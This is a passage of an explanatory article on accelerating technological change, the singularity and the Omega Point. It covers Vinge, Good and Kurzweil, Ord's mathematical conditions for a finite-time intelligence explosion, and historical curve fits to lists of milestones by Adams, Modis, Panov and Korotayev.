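# Accelerating Waves of Technology, the Singularity and the Omega Point

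## Waves of change, shrinking intervals and an endpoint

Accelerating change is the idea that the major steps in the history of life and technology follow one another faster and faster. Life on Earth is nearly four billion years old, farming about ten thousand, factory industry about two hundred and fifty, and the electronic computer about eighty. Some writers extend the sequence to machines more intelligent than people, and argue that the gaps will keep shrinking until change becomes too fast to follow, or even infinitely fast. That moment is usually called the technological singularity. A smaller group adds that minds living close to it would think so quickly that they would experience vast or endless stretches of time in a short period of clock time. They call the end of the process the Omega Point, a term from the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

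Suppose a great invention arrives in the year 3000, the next one eight years later, and every gap after that is half the gap before it: four years, two years, one year, six months, and so on. Each event that counts as a major step is a *transition*, which many authors call a wave. The *interval ratio* is the length of one interval divided by the length of the interval before it, here one half. The inventions get ever closer to the year 3016 but never reach it. That year is the *finite endpoint*, the date before which infinitely many transitions would occur if the pattern held.

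### Six claims

The whole story needs six claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

1. Historians can pick out the transitions and date them. Farming is easy to name and hard to date, because people took it up in different regions over several thousand years. Whoever draws up the list also has to decide whether printing belongs on it.

2. The intervals between transitions shrink. Anyone with a dated list can check this, though the answer is only as good as the list.

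3. The intervals shrink fast enough to add up to a finite date. Shrinking alone does not do it. Intervals of 60, 30, 20, 15 and 12 years (sixty divided by one, two, three, four and five) could go on getting shorter for ever, yet their total would grow past every limit, and there would be no endpoint.

4. The pattern will continue through future technologies. Authors have proposed plenty of candidates. Ecstadelic's *Nearing the Simulation Singularity*, for example, gives the name "Simulation Singularity" to the moment when people can no longer tell simulated worlds from reality. A name puts a candidate on the list, but the claim also needs a date for it and some reason to expect it on schedule.

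5. Minds will speed up along with everything else. *Subjective time* is time as measured by the thoughts or computing steps a mind goes through: a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would live a subjective year in about half a minute. The usual proposed route is *uploading*, which means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer that runs it.

6. The endpoint deserves the name Omega Point. For Teilhard that was a final convergence of consciousness, and for the physicist Frank Tipler it is a final state of the universe reached after infinite computation. An acceleration that ended in a crowd of rival machines with nothing in common would be an endpoint of some kind, but hardly a convergence.

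The fifth claim is the most prone to arithmetic errors. In *Interview with John Hazard*, the American writer and lecturer Terence McKenna (1998) put human conversation at about 100 hertz and a top computer of the day at 800 megahertz. He concluded that a person "downloaded" into the machine could do 800 million more things in the same moment, so that the last ten minutes of a life might hold all of history since the fall of Rome. His figures give a ratio of eight million. At that rate, ten minutes would hold about 150 years, roughly a tenth of the time since the fall of Rome. Any fixed speed-up would also give only a finite amount of experience in a finite time. Endless experience would need a mind whose speed rises without limit. For example, a mind that took an hour to live its first subjective year, half an hour for its second, a quarter of an hour for its third, and so on, would live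 through endless years in two hours.

Relativity adds another measure of time, *proper time*, which is the time shown by a clock carried along a given path. It can differ between travellers who think at the same speed. An astronaut who flies out and back at 87 percent of the speed of light ages five years while ten years pass on Earth. Thinking faster and taking a different path are separate ways to change how much experience fits between two events, and arguments about the Omega Point use both.

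The fifth claim does not depend on the first three. A fast upload would have extra subjective time even if history had never accelerated. People who reached a finite endpoint while thinking at ordinary speed would get no more time from it than anyone else.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Writers use "singularity" to mean an infinite value, a limit of prediction or an intelligence explosion, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

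In mathematics, a *singularity* is a point at which a formula's value grows without limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* adds that the equation stops giving physically useful results at that point, as happens in models of the centre of a black hole. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the technological use of the word to this mathematical meaning, with the rate of progress as the function that shoots upward. Its example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the Singularity by 2045 based on a "law of accelerating returns", an exponential trend in technological progress.

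*Exponential growth* has a constant doubling time, so it never reaches infinity at a finite date. A quantity that doubles every ten years is about a thousand times larger after a century, but still finite. Reaching infinity by a particular date requires faster growth, such as *hyperbolic growth*, whose doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time left before that date. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the second 50, the third 25, and so on, the quantity becomes infinite after 200 years.

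Even a hyperbolic curve may not reach infinity in the real world. The opening contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a collection of responses by writers including David Brin and Damien Broderick, argues that adding a resistive term, something like friction, to the equations removes the infinity, and that real processes always have such a term because nothing works perfectly. This objection rules out a literal infinity but leaves open how high the curve climbs before resistance limits it.

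The idea of a limit to prediction appeared earlier in writing about technology. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who created much of game theory and worked on early computers, died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. The words are Ulam's summary, though they are often quoted as von Neumann's own. Ulam uses quotation marks for von Neumann's remark just before it, that people may lose their curiosity about science, but not for the sentence about the singularity. That sentence does not mention thinking machines or a date.

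Both men knew "essential singularity" as a technical term. Near an ordinary singularity, like that of 1/x at zero, a function goes to infinity. Near an essential singularity, it comes arbitrarily close to every value but approaches no limit, finite or infinite. On the next page Ulam writes that von Neumann's deep knowledge of history shaped his forecasts "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is already known, but it cannot extend the function to an essential singularity. Ulam does not connect the two remarks, and he may have chosen the term for effect. Read together, though, they suggest a point where extrapolation from the past fails, even if no quantity becomes infinite.

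The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in a 1965 paper that machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", and Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes the core of the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

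Good's definition does not specify how long each redesign takes or how much it gains. An AI system's *generation time* is the time it needs to produce its successor. If every system needs two years, improvements continue indefinitely at regular intervals, with no finite endpoint. An endpoint requires generation times that shrink quickly enough. The *speed explosion* is the version of the argument that meets this requirement, with faster machines designing still faster machines in ever less time.

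Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, connected Good's intelligence explosion to the point beyond which the future can't be predicted. In a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He named four ways it could happen: computers could "wake up", large networks could do the same, interfaces could become so close that their users count as superhuman, or biology could improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on hardware continuing to improve steadily.

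Vinge expects a jump in speed because he compares machine intelligence with evolution. Natural selection tests changes in the world itself, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments faster still would open a gap like the one between humans and other animals, and they might create even more intelligent successors "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge calls the result a singularity because the models people now use would stop working there and "a new reality rules". In his view, science-fiction writers were the first to encounter it, as an opaque wall across the future. They could once set their wildest extrapolations millions of years ahead, but now the unknowable seemed to begin soon.

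Vinge calls the process "an exponential runaway", which doesn't require any value to become infinite, and his essay does not add up a series of intervals to reach a date. For him, superhuman intelligence makes the event a singularity, and he remarks that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. He also considered how the singularity might fail to happen. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most people supposed, or if critics such as Roger Penrose and John Searle were right about machine minds, the world would have very powerful machines, but none would ever develop a mind. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work.

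The weakest of Vinge's claims is that nobody can predict what follows the singularity. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* separates three ideas, which he calls Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He thinks whether the first two without the third would count as a singularity is a question about words, but he regards Unpredictability itself as a very strong claim. It implies that nobody can know anything about the world afterwards, so nobody has a reason to steer towards a good outcome, since no present action would have foreseeable effects. He offers two counterexamples: a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and it would have the values its makers gave it if they avoided serious mistakes. Those forecasts may be wrong, but they can be debated, and a strict limit on prediction would rule out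 that debate.

In an essay excerpted in Fabius Maximus' *The next singularity will change everything* (2019), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sorts the same material into three schools: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. He thinks the schools' core claims support each other but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who uses a smooth curve to date inventions that come after superhuman machines is predicting events that the Event Horizon school considers unpredictable. The smooth curve would also be wrong if the arrival of those machines caused a sudden break.

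In the same collection of comments, Broderick also reports that the transhumanist writer Anders Sandberg divides singularities into three kinds. Two are familiar: a Transcension, in which people become something more than human, and a Wall or Prediction Horizon. The third, the Inflexion Point, is the moment when an S-shaped curve of progress begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of progress rising to an infinite value.

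The term "singularity" is still used loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived, while describing it as an exponential with no single tipping point. Even if he is right about the technology, his statement does not support a finite endpoint.

### Waves and shocks

The imagery of waves and shocks comes mainly from Alvin Toffler, an American writer on social change. *How technology has already changed the world in my lifetime* (Noahpinion, 2023) summarizes the claim of his *Future Shock* (1970) as being that the pace of technological and social change leaves modern people overwhelmed. In *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, Gioia reports that the book sold at least six million copies and argues that the opposite of Toffler's prediction happened. John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) took up the theme,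 and SF Encyclopedia treats it as a forerunner of later fiction about information technology speeding out of control.

The series of waves comes from Toffler's *The Third Wave* (1980). The first wave is the spread of farming, which took thousands of years. The second is industrial civilisation, which took about three hundred years. The third is the information society, which Toffler expected to run its course in a few decades. These figures measure how long each wave takes to spread, not the time between the start of one wave and the start of the next, so they do not by themselves show that the intervals are shrinking. There are also only three figures, and the last was a forecast.

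In 1999 Yudkowsky turned Toffler's phrase into a scale of "future shock levels", from level 0, the technology of ordinary modern life, to level 4, the Singularity. Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance", and said it did not endorse any level as correct. Readers soon began to use the levels for whatever fascinated them. Yudkowsky objected in a mailing list post, *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, that he had meant to measure what no longer shocked a person, so someone at level 2 should be able to think about galactic exploration "without turning a hair". The scale therefore measures people's reactions to a technology and has no bearing on whether or when it arrives.

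Two authors connect the endpoint with a physical shock wave. When an aircraft reaches the speed of sound, the pressure waves that would otherwise run ahead of it pile up into a single abrupt front. Vinge uses this image to describe how warning time disappears. He wrote that new ideas had once taken decades to sink into the culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, so that the Singularity moves closer "like the shock in a compressible flow". He allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. McKenna credits an unnamed friend with the remark that history is "the shockwave which precedes the eschaton", the theologians' word for the last thing. McKenna meant that the coming event reaches back through time and causes the human history that leads up to it.

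Both images have a single shock, while Toffler's waves come in a series but are not shocks. The picture of the Singularity as a series of shock waves combines the two ideas. It is a loose image with no particular author, and it includes no claim about dates beyond the six above.

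## When shrinking intervals add up to a finite date

The ever-shorter intervals between inventions leading up to the year 3016 form a *geometric series*, a sum in which each term is a fixed multiple of the one before. If the first interval is a and the interval ratio is r, the total waiting time is S = a + ar + ar² + ar³ + …. Everything after the first term is r times the whole series, so S = a + rS, which gives S = a/(1 − r). This formula holds for any ratio between 0 and 1, but with a ratio of 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

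If the first interval is 2 years and the ratio is one half, the endpoint comes after 2/(1 − ½) = 4 years. If the first interval is 4 months and the ratio is 0.9, it comes after 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The acceleration in the second series would seem much more gradual to anyone living through it, because it takes 22 intervals to cover more than nine tenths of the 40 months, compared with four intervals for the same share of the 4 years.

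Small changes in the ratio move the endpoint more as the ratio approaches 1. Starting from an interval of 4 months, a ratio of 0.95 puts the endpoint 80 months away, and a ratio of 0.99 puts it 400 months away, more than 33 years. At exactly 1 there is no endpoint. If an estimate of 0.95 comes from a handful of roughly dated events and could easily be wrong by 0.05 either way, it doesn't show that there is an endpoint.

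### Shrinking to zero is not enough

The intervals of 60, 30, 20, 15 and 12 years, which never reach an endpoint, are sixty times the terms of the *harmonic series*, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. In this series, 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on, so the sum eventually passes any number. It grows very slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 10^43 to pass 100.

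Each harmonic interval is shorter than the one before, but the ratios between successive intervals (1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on) approach 1. A geometric series of shrinking intervals has an endpoint because its ratio stays fixed below 1. When the ratio approaches 1, the sum can be finite or infinite. The intervals 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on also have ratios that approach 1, yet they add up to about 1.64.

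When events arrive at an exponentially rising rate, the intervals between them shrink harmonically. Suppose inventions start at one a year and the rate doubles every ten years. After a century they arrive about a thousand times as fast, one every eight or nine hours, and there have been nearly 15,000 of them. The gap after the nth invention is roughly 14.4/(n + 14.4) years, which is the harmonic pattern with a later starting point. The gaps shrink toward zero, but the number of inventions is still finite at every date.

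If the rate of events is instead inversely proportional to the time left, it equals C/(t∗ − t), where t∗ is the endpoint, t is the present date and C is a constant. Each halving of the remaining time then contains the same number of events. Infinitely many halvings fit in before t∗, so infinitely many events do too. The intervals between events form a geometric series, with a ratio of one half when C is about 1.4 and 0.9 when C is about 9.5.

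Even an infinite rate does not guarantee infinitely many events. If the yearly rate is one divided by the square root of the number of years left before the endpoint, the rate becomes infinite there, but only twenty events happen in the last hundred years.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Counting transitions requires somebody to draw up a list. Many models avoid this by following a single quantity A, such as population, knowledge or the capability of AI systems, and relating its growth to its size:

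dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the rate at which A grows, and k is a constant. The exponent r sets how strongly that rate depends on A. It is unrelated to the interval ratio, which writers also call r. A grows linearly when r = 0 and exponentially when r = 1. When r is above 1, A grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at a finite date.

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at first by 10 percent a year. It reaches infinity after 10 years if r = 2, after 100 years if r = 1.1, and after 1,000 years if r = 1.01, but never if r = 1. Yet the first doubling takes 6.91 years when r is 1.01 and 6.93 years when r is 1, a difference of nine days, which is too small to detect in any real measurement of knowledge or capability.

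Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines recent economic models of AI research in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research organisation Forethought published on 28 August 2026. He explains that the exponent in these models depends on two effects. Twice as many researchers produce less than twice as many ideas because they duplicate each other's work, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers, more efficient systems amount to more researchers, and the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much of the extra labour remains useful after duplication and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. There is an endpoint only if λ exceeds β. Ord adds that A in these models stands for computing efficiency, so they describe an explosion in the supply of research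 labour rather than in intelligence.

His main complaint about the equation is that it leaves nothing between exponential growth and an endpoint. To find out what lies between, he replaces kA^r with an arbitrary function f(A). When A grows at the rate f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the times for every gain from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t∗ = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

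If the integral converges to a finite value, A becomes infinite at that time. If it diverges, A may grow for ever but stays finite at every time. Ord calls the requirement that the integral converge the *blow-up condition*. He also requires f(A) to stay positive, because otherwise A would stop growing before it became infinite.

The function A log A narrowly fails the condition. It rises faster than A, so growth at that rate eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) diverges, and the solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t, a double exponential. Such a quantity squares itself at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Its doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, which are again the terms of the harmonic series.

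A table of growth rates at the end of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* places this case among its neighbours. These are some of its rows:

| Growth rate f(A) | How A grows | Finite endpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | in a straight line | no |
| √A | as t² | no |
| A | as e^t | no |
| A log A | as e^(e^t) | no |
| A (log A)² | as e^(1/(t∗ − t)) | yes |
| A² | as 1/(t∗ − t) | yes |
| e^A | as −log(t∗ − t) | yes |

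The last row is unusual because a quantity that grows at the rate e^A lags behind every hyperbola until just before the end, then rises sharply to infinity.

Ord offers a real-world case that could follow A log A, in which A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of A because researchers learn a little from one another. He later discovered that Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the technological singularity, had used nearly the same argument against a mathematical singularity in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil thought that the value of a network to each user grows only with the logarithm of its size, n, so its total value grows as n log n. He also doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

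In Kurzweil's own growth model, the resources for computation grow at a steady exponential rate whatever happens to knowledge, as Sandberg (2009) points out in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. The model avoids a finite endpoint only because of this assumption. If knowledge also made those resources grow faster, which seems likely, the same equations would produce one.

In these continuous models, only a narrow range of growth is faster than exponential but never reaches an endpoint. Raising the logarithm in A log A to any power above 1 brings the endpoint back, and Ord concedes that duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily push growth out of this range. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that William Nordhaus's 2015 test of the singularity hypothesis on economic data did not distinguish growth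 that becomes infinite at a finite date from growth that only keeps accelerating.

### Steps take time

All these equations assume that every gain in A starts producing further gains at once, but real feedback has a delay. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the howl gets louder in steps of that length. Nobody hears the steps, and a smooth curve describes the howl well enough. When an AI system helps design better chips or train its successor, the result may take months or years, and Ord shows that delays of this kind change the conditions for an endpoint.

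If the generation time is fixed at one year, capability stays finite at every date, because only a finite number of steps happen before then and each adds a finite amount. This is true however large the gains are. If each step added e^A to A, capability would grow as a tower of exponentials, one level higher every year, and would still be finite at every date. The same holds if the generation time varies but never falls below some minimum. With a minimum of one day, a decade can contain at most 3,653 steps.

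An endpoint therefore requires generation times that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Ord calls this the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher. Philosophers call infinitely many acts in a finite time a supertask. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the condition, but 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not. In the early models by Ray Solomonoff and Moravec, faster machines shorten the wait for the next generation enough to meet it.

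The other requirement is that capability grows without bound as the steps continue. The gains can shrink from step to step, as long as their total eventually exceeds any limit, as it does with gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

Under Ord's *Singularity Theorem*, a process made of such steps has a finite endpoint if and only if both conditions hold. If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many steps happen before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite sum, A never passes that sum, however many steps there are. If the times have a finite sum and the gains do not, infinitely many steps happen before the endpoint and carry A past every level.

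Two of Ord's examples have strange consequences. In the first, the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, and every step multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048. The fourth step, just over two years from the start, takes it to a number with 620 digits, yet the process has no endpoint. In the second, the nth generation time is 1/n^1.01 years, slightly shorter than in the first example, and the nth step adds only 1/n to A. This process reaches an endpoint after about a hundred years, but one second before then, A is only about 2,200.

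Whether growth has a finite endpoint is therefore a poor guide to how drastic it is. The process without an endpoint would transform the world in two years, while the process with one would grow only as much in a century, up to its last second, as something that doubles every nine years.

A fixed delay rules out the endpoint even if research projects overlap instead of coming in separate steps. Ord also considers a smooth version in which the growth rate today depends on the level of A one generation time ago. If the generation time is fixed, the growth rate over the next generation time depends only on levels that A has already reached. Those levels are finite, so A is still finite at the end of that period, and the same argument applies to each period after it.

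### Why a falling doubling time can mislead

Forecasters often track doubling time, which combines the length of a step with its gain. A step that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. Doubling time is convenient for comparing processes, but it hides the length of each step, which the endpoint depends on.

Suppose each generation takes exactly one year and A squares itself each time, going from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. A doubles about 3.3 times during the first year, so its average doubling time is 3.6 months. This falls to 1.8 months in the second year and 0.9 in the third. Although the average doubling time halves each year, there is no endpoint, because every generation still takes a full year. Adding the doubling times as a geometric series gives a little over seven months, but that sum counts only one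 doubling from each year, and each year contains more doublings than the last.

Rising growth rates don't establish a finite date either. Ord points out that if a measure of AI capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, continuing the pattern would make it grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is faster than any exponential, but it stays finite at every date, even though the economic models might suggest hyperbolic growth from the first three months.

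The blow-up condition and the Zeno condition both concern the whole future of a process, so we cannot tell from any finite run of measurements whether it has an endpoint. This applies to historical lists as much as to AI. Intervals of 8, 4, 2 and 1 thousand years could continue with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which have a finite sum, or with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which do not. Predicting an endpoint from them requires a reason to expect the halving to continue. Ord therefore treats measured returns as limited evidence and suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the large training runs.

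### Infinite on which scale?

Applying any of this to intelligence requires a number for A, and researchers disagree about how to get one. Some measure what a system can do. The AI researcher François Chollet prefers to measure how efficiently it learns new abilities. Even if researchers agreed on which of two systems was more intelligent, they would still have to decide how far apart to place them on a scale. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system. But Elo is logarithmic in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so measured by those odds, the same programs have improved exponentially.

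The claim that intelligence grows "faster than exponentially" therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. Whether there is a finite endpoint is the same on both scales, because the logarithm of A grows without limit whenever A does. If A becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm becomes infinite on that date too.

The protection fails when one measure can go to infinity while another stays finite. Suppose a system gets 4 percent of its answers wrong this year, then 3, 2 and 1 percent in the following years, and finally none. Its number of answers per mistake goes from 25 to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity. That is a true hyperbola with an endpoint, but the system has only reached a perfect score. Ord compares this with the edge of a black hole, where an infinite value in the first equations turned out to come from the choice of coordinates.

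He thinks the same caution applies to the time horizon, a widely used measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a human would need for the tasks an AI system can complete. The time horizon could become infinite if a system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of computer work it tests, even if the system still lacked creativity or couldn't keep learning. Similarly, a system with infinite computing power might still be weak at tasks whose answers are hard to score. So some infinities may be physically possible but uninteresting.

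### Floors and ceilings

Two kinds of limit can stop an acceleration before its endpoint. The more familiar is a ceiling on A. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network or a shortage of training data might impose a lower ceiling first. In the simplest model of a ceiling, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, the second term is negligible while A is small but cancels the first when A reaches K. Growth therefore starts out exponential and levels off as A approaches K, forming an S-curve. We can subtract a similar term from the equations for faster kinds of growth. This gives a precise form to the "resistive term" from the 1998 debate over Vinge's essay.

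The other limit is a floor on generation time, which Ord considers particularly likely. Some feedback loops take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software around it. Others take months, such as training a new model, or decades, such as developing new chipmaking machines. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI research better, so they would soon run out of improvements if the slow ones did not advance. Progress could shorten each loop by a large factor, but probably not indefinitely.

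A minimum generation length keeps A from becoming infinite at a finite date, but growth can still be fast. Suppose the first generation takes 2 years, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and A doubles every generation, but no generation can take less than a week. The halving continues for seven generations and stops eleven days before the four years that the full series would add up to, when A has grown 128-fold. A then doubles every week, which is ordinary exponential growth, and in one more year it would grow several quadrillion-fold unless it hit a ceiling.

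Ord expects that an intelligence explosion, if one happens, would roughly start at the exponential pace of human research, speed up as machines shorten the loop, settle into a much faster exponential when the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off under a ceiling. Only the second phase is faster than exponential. He warns that this doesn't make the process safe, because even a tenfold speed-up with no change in the shape of the curve would pack a decade of progress into each year.

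### What an infinity in a model means

Hardly anyone who uses these models expects progress to become infinite. Ord is not sure that anybody in the field does. Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find infinite progress in a finite time plausible, except possibly in Tipler's cosmology.

Sandberg would judge a growth model by how well it fits the past and present, even if it contains an infinity. Some economists have concluded that such a model must be wrong. Sandberg describes an argument of this kind about the equation dA/dt = kA^r. If r is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at some future date, and if r is below 1, it started from nothing at some past date. Rejecting both results leaves r = 1, which gives exponential growth. The argument works only if the equation holds for all of time, which can't be expected of any simple model of an economy. Physicists use Newton's and Einstein's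 theories of gravity wherever they fit the observations, although both contain infinities.

A predicted infinity is still informative, because it gives a date by which the model must fail. If A cannot be infinite, the equation has to fail before t∗, either because a neglected factor takes over or because the process turns into something else. The geophysicists Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". That goes a little further than the mathematics, which shows that the equation must fail but not whether an abrupt transition or a gentle slowdown follows. The equation can also fail long before t∗. Johansen and Sornette's fits put t∗ for world population around 2052, but the population's growth rate had already peaked in 1970.

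## Lists of past milestones and the dates read off them

Most of the evidence that transitions come at ever shorter intervals consists of dated lists of past events. The American historian Henry Adams calculated an end date from such a sequence long before anyone spoke of a technological singularity. In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay he finished on 1 January 1909 and which appears in the collection *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he supposed that human thought passes through phases, as water changes from ice to liquid to steam. He looked for a law that would determine how long each phase lasts.

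Adams first compared history to the comet of 1843, which swung round the sun within hours at about 350 miles a second, but he thought even the comet accelerated too slowly to match. He estimated that the power of society had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900. So he turned to the "law of squares" from electricity, and assumed that thought in each phase moves at the square of its speed in the phase before. Each phase then lasts the square root of the previous one's length. Electrical force depends on the square of a distance, but that implies nothing about the length of historical periods. Adams offered the formula as an amateur's guess and left physicists to find a better one.

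Adams dated the Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900 and inferred from its 300 years that the Religious Phase before it must have lasted 90,000. The Electric Phase would last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917. An Ethereal Phase would then last about four years and bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities in the ...". Adams added that if the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, thought would reach that limit around 2025.

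If we keep taking square roots, the later phases last 4 years, then 2, 1.4, 1.2, 1.1 and so on. Their lengths approach one year but never fall below it, so the rule gives no end date. The date 1921 comes from Adams's decision to stop after the Ethereal Phase.

A year has no special place in the history of thought. It appears as the limit only because Adams measured in years. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 months is 60 months, or 5 years. The same rule gives a different end date for every unit:

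| Unit of time | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |
| decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| days | 11 months | 18 days | 1900 |

A geometric series doesn't have this problem, because halving an interval gives the same result in any unit.

### Kurzweil's countdown

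The best-known modern charts of this kind are in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). They illustrate his law of accelerating returns, the claim that biological and technological evolution speed up because each stage provides the means of building the next. For example, DNA-guided evolution produced brains, which then produced technology. Success also attracts money. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in revenue by 2005, and its research budgets grew accordingly.

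Kurzweil calls a change in fundamental technical approach a paradigm shift, and estimates that the rate of such shifts is "right now doubling every decade". By this estimate, all the progress of the twentieth century would take about twenty years at the pace of 2000, and the twenty-first century will bring about a thousand times as much progress.

His chart "Countdown to Singularity" has a dot for each of his chosen events, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The dot for the origin of life is at two billion years on the vertical axis, because complex cells took that long to follow. The dot for the personal computer is at fourteen years, the wait until the World Wide Web.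 The dots lie close to a straight line, which means that the wait after each event is a similar fraction of how long ago that event happened.

### Two lists and nearly the same curve

Kurzweil chose the events on that chart himself, but he also reproduced a list by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster in Geneva. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, drew on thirteen sets of milestones and assumed all the turning points were equally important. He merged similar events into 28 clusters, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil's version has 27 because it leaves out the Big Bang and begins with the Milky Way.

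At about the same time, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, working in Moscow, compiled a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions". It runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, and includes the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools, farming, the first states and steam power. Neither man knew of the other's work.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted the same kind of curve to both lists. Andrey Korotayev, who works in Moscow on mathematical models of history, first turned each interval into a rate. If the next milestone comes a hundred years later, the rate is one per hundred years. He then searched for the endpoint that gave the best fit. For the Modis list he found

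rate = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where t is the year and the rate is in transitions per year. The equation gives about one transition per century around 1829, one per thousand years around the year 29, and one per billion years two billion years ago. Its R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, is 0.999. For Panov's list the best endpoint was 2027, again with an R² of 0.999, and the time left appeared to the power 1.01, which is almost a plain hyperbola.

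Korotayev shows that Kurzweil is mistaken in describing the same data as exponential. Exponential growth makes a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, but Kurzweil's points make one when both axes are logarithmic, which indicates a hyperbola. A rate that had always doubled every ten years would have been a thousand times lower in 1900 than in 2000, and a million times lower in 1800, which is too low to account for the industrial revolution, let alone the origin of mammals.

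The two descriptions agree for a short while. In Korotayev's equation, the rate doubles each time half the remaining time passes. That took a hundred years from 1829 and would take twelve from 2005, close to the ten years Kurzweil gives for each doubling. The next two doublings would take six years and three years, while Kurzweil's would still take ten.

Korotayev thinks the rate of transitions began to slow some decades before 2029, when the equation would make it infinite. World population also followed a hyperbola, with an endpoint around 2027, until its growth began to slow in the early 1970s. The equation contains no slowdown, so he bases his conclusion on the comparison with population and on studies that report slower economic and scientific growth.

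The comparison has some support. Korotayev reports calculations by Alexey Fomin showing that, during human history, population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 from each transition to the next, while the intervals between transitions shrank by about the same factor. We would expect this if more people meant more inventors. But population growth and the pace of transitions would no longer be linked in this way if machines did much of the inventing.

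The endpoint also depends on the method. Panov fitted a geometric series to his own list, with each phase 2.67 times shorter than the last, and got 2004. Korotayev's later fit to the same list gives 2027. Another Russian author, Sergey Grinchenko, used a different series and method in 2001 and got 1981. He took the years since then to be a period of slowing.

### Four or five transitions since 2000

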